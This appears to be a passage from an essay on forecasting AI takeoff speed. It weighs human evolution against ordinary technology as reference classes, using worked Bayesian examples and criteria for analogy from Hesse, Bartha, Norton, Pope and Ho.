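The lesson also applies to large projects, as Flyvbjerg's records of cost overruns show. A planner with records of hundreds of finished dams has good reason to raise the cost estimate for the next one. The choice of class can still matter, as in the road tunnel example, but all the candidates are at least construction projects with a budget and a final cost.

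A commenter on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on less repetitive questions against Yudkowsky, noting that simple statistical models generally beat experts at forecasting politics and foreign affairs. The experts who relied on a single grand theory did particularly badly. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Tetlock's book, attributed the experts' poor results to bad incentives. He was surprised to hear that simple models could have predicted something like the instability of the Soviet Union, and suspected that someone had built them after the fact.

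Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments, taught its volunteers to use reference classes. But *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, a post about forecasting in the project, says the method suits only some questions. One question was whether any government force would gain control of the Somali town of Kismayo before 1 November 2012, and it isn't obvious which past events belong in its reference class. Such questions at least get an answer within months, so forecasters can learn from many results which comparisons work. Tetlock's findings are still a good reason to doubt anyone who bases great confidence about AI takeoff on one favourite history, whether human evolution or economic growth.

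Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, thought people were using the term "outside view" for methods that didn't deserve its good reputation. Someone had told him that forecasters must use the outside view for takeoff because nobody has ever seen a takeoff. He considered this backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs.

Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists eight practices that people call the "outside view", including extending a trend, deferring to surveys of experts, and distrusting any idea that sounds like science fiction. Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines appears both on this list and on his list of inside views. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class, and asks people to name the method they are using.

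A critical reviewer of the post replied that people also misuse words like "truth", and that asking them what they mean is usually enough. Another reader kept both terms because they mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. That difference is useful, but not every argument from a pattern is reliable.

Kokotajlo also separates reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and weaker similarities. His example is someone torn between thinking of AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species, which closely resembles the choice between the two histories. By this standard, the rise of humans is an analogy, because it happened only once. The technology records contain enough cases to count as a reference class for a new kind of ship, for example, but placing AI in that class still requires an argument by analogy.

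### Mixing the two classes

A forecaster who cannot choose between the classes can use both. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a LessWrong post, recommends using several reference classes and saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view".

Here is how a mixture works, with invented numbers throughout. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a jump has an 80% chance if human evolution is the right guide to AI and a 10% chance if ordinary technology is. She gives evolution a weight of 30% and technology a weight of 70%, meaning her probabilities that each is the right guide. Her overall chance of a jump is

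0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

or 31%. She then looks at AI's record so far and finds it smooth. She thinks a smooth record had a 50% chance of appearing if evolution is the right guide and a 90% chance if technology is. By Bayes' rule, her new weight for evolution is

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.19

The weight for technology rises to about 81%, and the chance of a jump falls to

0.19 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23

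or 23%. The calculation is simple, but someone who disagrees with her inputs can get a very different answer from the same record. The table changes the starting weight and the two likelihoods, which are the chances of seeing a smooth record under each class.

| Starting weight for evolution | Chance of a jump before seeing the record | After, with likelihoods of 50% and 90% | After, with likelihoods of 80% and 95% |
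|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 23% | 29% |
| 70% | 59% | 50% | 56% |

The starting weight makes the most difference here, and forecasters can't look it up in a database. It reflects how far the forecaster thinks AI shares the causes that produced each history, which is what Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about. The likelihoods depend on the same kind of judgement. Someone who expects a threshold well above the ability of today's systems would expect smooth progress until AI reached it, and could set both likelihoods at 90%, in which case the record would not change the starting weight.

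The 80% and the 10% are open to dispute too. Forecasters can at least use records of technologies to estimate a range for the 10%, but they can't get a range for the 80% from a single case. Because evidence can change only the weights in this calculation, the result stays between 10% and 80% however strong the evidence is. A forecaster who thinks AI might resemble neither history has to add a third possibility and invent another weight for it.

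Kokotajlo warns against combining inside and outside views with weights chosen by intuition, and denies that Tetlock's tournaments support the practice. Writing the weights down is still useful, because it shows two people where they disagree. Two people might start with weights of 30% and 70% for evolution, and agree that a smooth record is 50% likely if evolution is the right reference class and 90% likely if ordinary technology is. The second person would then need to see about three independent smooth records to reach the first person's starting weight. Successive years of AI progress are not independent, because they come largely from the same companies using similar methods, so the two could keep disagreeing for a long time.

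## Tests for deciding which history applies

How much weight a forecaster gives to human evolution or ordinary technology depends on how far she thinks AI shares the causes behind each. Several writers have proposed rules for judging this without relying on taste. A fair rule must treat both histories alike, and people must be able to apply it without first deciding which answer they want.

### Extending a trend past a change in its causes

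Before the 2008 debate, Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory of optimization fitted past growth curves. Yudkowsky admitted that this had never occurred to him. During the debate, he answered that such curves become unreliable when someone extends them past a change in the causes that produced them.

His example was Moore's law. In 2008 he did not object to extending it to 2015, because human engineers would still be designing the chips. He did object to extending it past the arrival of machines that think far faster than people, because the pace of improvement depends partly on how fast the designers think.

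Where a trend fails this test, Yudkowsky relies on what he calls a "weak inside view", a causal argument strong enough to predict the direction of a change but too rough to predict its size. If engineers thought a million times faster, he would expect computers to improve faster, but he wouldn't say how much faster or whether growth would stay exponential. He couldn't think of a historical case in which this kind of argument and a trend had led to rival predictions, so he had no record of how well it works.

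In 2001, Yudkowsky asked Ray Kurzweil why his graph of Moore's law continued unchanged to the point where a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep the law going. Yudkowsky found this hard to believe, because a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds. If it still took 18 months to double the speed of computers, it would spend 1.5 million years of thought on each doubling.

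A commenter on the 2008 rule pointed out that engineers already used computers to design and check the next generation of chips, but Moore's law had not sped up. Suppose each generation takes twice as much design work, but better software lets each engineer do twice as much. The two changes cancel out, and chips keep improving at the old pace. The commenter added that people who had planned on beating the trend had mostly done badly, while people who expected it to continue had done well.

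Yudkowsky answered that the two changes are unlikely to keep cancelling out, because chips would have to become much harder to design at exactly the time AIs took over the research. The commenter is right that help from machines doesn't guarantee a speed-up. For example, Google DeepMind's October 2026 report describes AI writing most of the code without significantly speeding up progress. But design software helps people with a job they still do, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about machines that replace them.

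Economists who accept the Lucas critique, Lucas's argument about inflation and unemployment, try to build forecasts from what they call microfoundations. These are things that a change of policy doesn't affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology. For AI, Yudkowsky wants to know how much extra progress comes from having more minds, or from faster, larger or better-designed ones.

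Yudkowsky expected more minds to help least and better design to help most. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones. No number of chimpanzees could match the intellectual output of one human. Hanson's model of an economy run by emulated brains adds only more minds, so Yudkowsky thought its growth forecasts were too low. Hanson replied that every model leaves out important factors, and that he had never said the ones his left out were small.

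The evolution class does poorly on the causal test because natural selection and small groups of foragers produced the human rise, while paid researchers and gradient descent produce AI. The technology class does better for now, because people still direct most AI research, as they did the development of ships and engines. It will become less reliable as AI takes over that work. If this change has begun, the test implies a speedup like the one METR estimates, a rough doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress.

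However, some trends survive changes in their causes. Moore's law continued through several kinds of hardware. Another of Yudkowsky's commenters suggested that competition kept it steady, because chipmakers only needed to stay slightly ahead of their rivals and so spent money on overcoming each obstacle as it approached. Yudkowsky thinks Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations. If so, the trend could survive changes in hardware as long as the competition continued. Anyone using the test has to know which cause kept the trend going, and people often find out only when the trend breaks.

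### Pope's rule for discarding a precedent

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* proposes a stricter rule. If people understand the mechanism behind humans' sudden rise, and AI development lacks it, they should stop using evolution to forecast the pace of AI, even as an illustration.

Pope explains the rule with a story about cars. Engineers have built several prototypes, none of which can carry as much as one strong person. Someone warns that larger models may explode, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers discover that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and fitted its cars with armed landmines instead of hubcaps. The only lesson for other carmakers is to avoid landmines. If they relied on EVO-Inc.'s crash data, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire.

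In a later exchange with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, Pope restated the argument in terms of probability. The question is whether some general tendency makes learning systems leap ahead. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 20% chance before considering human history, and thinks that a human leap was certain if the tendency exists. How much she learns from the human leap depends on how likely it was without the tendency. If that chance was 5%, her new probability is

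(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

The table repeats the calculation for two higher figures. All the inputs are invented.

| Chance of a human leap without a general tendency | Probability of the tendency, given the human leap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

Pope thinks the right figure is close to 100%. He argues that, for reasons specific to evolution, a leap was bound to follow once people could pass on what they learned. If so, human history gives forecasters no reason to change their forecasts about AI. Pope thinks Soares, who coined the term "sharp left turn", needs a figure close to zero.

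Mowshowitz asked Pope to imagine that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years. He thought such a history would make people less worried about a leap in AI, so the actual history should make them more worried. Pope answered that such a history would contradict nearly everything he believed about how learning systems improve. Pope's position is consistent, because an outcome that was certain whether or not AI will leap is not evidence about AI, but it requires him to be very sure of his explanation for the actual history.

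Mowshowitz then conceded that if the human leap was close to inevitable, people should discuss its mechanism and leave evolution out. He added that most people would never have taken the mechanism seriously without seeing what it had done. This seems a good use of the human case even on Pope's terms, since people can use history to decide what to look for in AI without using it to estimate the odds of finding it.

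Mowshowitz mainly objects that the rule would exclude most reference classes, because people can explain many past events and can nearly always find some way in which the explanation doesn't fit AI. For example, the rule would exclude the atomic bomb because physicists understand chain reactions in uranium, and no such reaction takes place in a computer. But if the mechanism is described more generally, as each step setting off more than one further step, a self-improving AI might share it.

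The rise of humans is ambiguous in the same way. If people pulled ahead because they stopped losing nearly everything a brain had learned when it died, AI training has no close counterpart. If they pulled ahead because learners began to build on one another's work, AI systems could still do the same. Mowshowitz argues that AIs doing AI research would be very much like people working out how to teach other people.

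In his best answer, Pope accepts that more search brings more progress in both evolution and AI, but argues that the increase in search happens differently in each. AI developers increase search step by step, so he expects progress to continue much as before. Culture suddenly put to use about a billion times more learning than evolution had been using. Forecasters can therefore try to measure how much unused learning a new method could release.

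Ordinary technology does better under the rule. Christiano argues that it improves smoothly because many people compete to improve the same thing, and this is also true of AI. But the rule doesn't help when people don't understand a precedent, and *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* argues that they don't understand the rise of humans. A forecaster who agrees might choose the 50% row of the table. Human history would then raise her estimate modestly, from 20% to 33%.

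### Hesse's and Bartha's criteria for a good analogy

The simplest proposal for telling good analogies from bad ones is to count similarities. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they share another. But there is no agreed way to count properties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) points out that people choose which properties to mention. For example, an advocate of the evolution class will list the ways neural networks resemble brains, and a critic will list the differences.

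In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for predicting by analogy. The two cases must share observable features. In the known case, those features must be causally connected to the feature someone wants to predict. And the cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once treated heat as a fluid. The analogy was useful until they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

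Hesse's conditions are a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. He correctly predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted laboratory electricity, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction. What counts as essential also depends on the conclusion. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but someone who knows that a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter can still sensibly guess that a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area.

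The philosopher Paul Bartha's 2010 book, *By Parallel Reasoning*, gives a test for arguments by analogy. According to Easwaran's review, the person making the argument first states how the predicted feature is connected to the known features in the known case, then works out which of those features are critical to the connection. The conclusion is plausible if the new case shares at least one critical feature and is not known to lack any of them.

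Bartha defends this with the example of a used-car buyer who has not ruled out one car and finds a second that shares some of the features she cares about. If she knows of no relevant difference between them, it would be irrational to rule out the second without looking further. "Plausible" here means only that a conclusion deserves investigation.

Thomas Reid's eighteenth-century argument for life on Mars shows how new evidence can strengthen or weaken an analogy. Reid noted that Mars, like Earth, orbits the Sun, turns on its axis and has a moon. The analogy looked much weaker once scientists learned that life on Earth depends on liquid water, which Mars lacks. It looked stronger again when they found that Mars had water billions of years ago. But life on Earth may have begun in tide pools, which would weaken the analogy again, because the moons of Mars are too small to raise tides.

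Bartha's procedure can be applied to the inference from apes to AI. In the known case, the human line, modest changes to an ape's brain preceded a leap in technology. The conclusion to test is that modest changes to a neural network could lead to a similar leap.

Choosing between the two histories first requires explaining how brains are connected to technology. People had large brains for some 200,000 years before they farmed, so brain size alone is not enough to explain the growth of technology. A fuller account is that better brains let people learn more from one another, knowledge began to accumulate faster than people lost it, and technology and population then grew quickly. Four features are critical to this account or to the speed of the change.

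| Feature of the human rise | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|
| The learner became more capable as it became larger or better designed | Yes |
| Learners built on one another's knowledge | Partly: AI systems pass on notes and code, but people still connect most of the steps |
| An enormous amount of learning had been going to waste | Not in training; to a much smaller extent in use |
| The search had not been rewarding technology before | No for overall usefulness; perhaps for abilities that nobody measures |

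Because of the known differences in the two bottom rows, we cannot conclude that AI will repeat a leap as large and sudden as the human one. We can still draw the weaker conclusion that AI progress could speed up sharply once systems can build on one another's work with little human help. This conclusion requires only the features in the two top rows, and nothing yet known about AI rules them out for future systems.

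Bartha then judges how strong the surviving analogy is. For predictions from causes to effects, the philosopher John Norton lists five considerations in *The Material Theory of Induction*, his critical account of theories such as Bartha's:

1. Strength of the original connection: moderate at best, since the human rise happened once and researchers still disagree about its cause.
2. Extent of the match: AI clearly shares one of the two features that the weaker conclusion needs, and partly shares the other.
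3. Supporting analogies: farming and industry also sped up growth, and Hanson thinks better ways of sharing innovations were a large part of the reason.
4. Competing analogies: most of the technologies that AI Impacts studied improved without a large, clear jump.
5. Counteracting causes: experiments take time, computer chips are scarce, and people check much of what AI systems produce.

No competing analogy or counteracting cause is strong enough on its own to overturn the weaker conclusion, but together they leave it with only modest support.

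The technology class also passes. Its critical feature is competition, which Christiano thinks keeps progress smooth. AI developers compete in the same way, and there is no known critical difference as long as people direct the research. Both a smooth takeoff and a sharp acceleration are therefore plausible under Bartha's procedure, which provides no way to choose between them.

The test is also easier to pass when less is known. The car buyer can't rule out a car because of a fault she doesn't know about, and an analogy with AI can pass simply because nobody understands neural networks well enough to find the critical difference. Easwaran makes the related criticism that Bartha relies too much on good judgement to assess similarity.

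As Bartha explains in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), Norton wants philosophers to stop searching for a universal schema for analogy and to look in each case for the particular fact that makes an inference work. Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains from the way light and shadow moved across its surface. The inference worked because light casts shadows there in the same way as on Earth. The Moon's large depressions also looked like seas, but that analogy failed because they contained no water.

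If Norton is right, the argument from apes to AI must rest on a fact about learning that is true of both brains and neural networks, such as a level of copying accuracy above which any group of learners starts to accumulate knowledge. The simulations of culture described earlier suggest such a level may exist, but nobody has measured one in AI systems.

### Ho's comparison by levels

In 2021 Anson Ho tried to sort out the comparisons between evolution and AI in the takeoff debate by separating three levels. The outer algorithm is the search for a good learner, which evolution carried out for brains and researchers carry out for AI. The inner algorithm is the learning itself, by a brain or by gradient descent. The effects are what the resulting abilities do in the world. Ho adapted the first two levels from Byrnes and took the general idea from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished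 the problem a system solves from its method and its hardware.

Ho then listed seven similarities and seven differences, and marked the level or levels at which each applies.

| Level | Similarities | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | Number of neurons or parameters | Training environment; order in which skills appear; supply of useful data; energy use |
| Inner and outer | Computing power needed; structure of the learner | What the process optimises for; AI's ability to copy, enlarge and improve itself |
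| Outer | Even a blind search found intelligence | Selection pressures kept changing in evolution, while developers always select for usefulness |
| Outer and effects | Sudden gains from cumulative culture; thresholds | None listed |
| Effects | Short timescale of the human rise | None listed |

Separating the levels is useful because a similarity at one may imply nothing about another. For example, a network with as many connections as a brain need not change the economy as people did. Ho thinks the effects matter most for takeoff, so he gives less weight to similarities in the inner algorithm. He also trusts the comparisons more for showing that something is plausible than for estimating numbers.

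Some entries are weaker evidence about takeoff than they look. For the computing power needed, Ho uses Cotra's estimate that evolution performed the equivalent of about 10⁴¹ calculations between the first animals and modern humans. The largest AI training runs had used about 10²⁴ by the end of 2021. The evolution figure is a rough upper limit on the computation needed to find intelligence by searching, so it helps estimate when AI will arrive but is of little use for estimating how suddenly.

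Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have analysed a different weakness in the claim that a blind search found intelligence. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it failed on nearly every other, so its success there is weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Abilities such as complex learning and memory are better evidence when they evolved separately in several lineages, because the observers would exist even if only their own lineage had evolved them.

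The choice between the two histories is less stark when made separately for each level. A brain is a better comparison than a ship for the inner algorithm, because ships don't learn. Engineering is the better comparison for the outer algorithm, because researchers choose their goals and can plan ahead. Neither history is clearly better for effects. The rise of humans is the only case in which a new kind of mind changed the world, but economists have much better records of farming and industry.

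However, six of Ho's 14 comparisons fit more than one level, and the boundary between inner and outer may not last. When AI systems design their successors, the learner becomes part of the search for better learners, which Ho lists as one of the differences from evolution. His levels therefore start to merge when forecasters most need to distinguish them. Ho was unsure whether the framework would be useful.

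### Features that decide the comparison

The four tests differ in strictness, but applying any of them means asking what caused the earlier change and whether AI has the same cause. Five features keep coming up:

- Stable target: whether the search has been rewarding the same thing all along. The LessWrong post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* descent compares training a model for a task to selective breeding instead of natural selection, and a breeder can keep the same aim for generations.
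- Inheritance of learning: how much of what one learner discovers reaches the next, and how much was being lost before.
- Spread of innovations: whether rivals can adopt an improvement, which mainly affects how far one project can pull ahead.
- Foresight: whether the search can accept a setback now for a gain later, as researchers can and natural selection can't.
- Growth of the key input: whether something the process depends on is rapidly becoming cheaper, as computing power has for AI. If AI systems can do the research, skilled labour will become cheaper in the same way.
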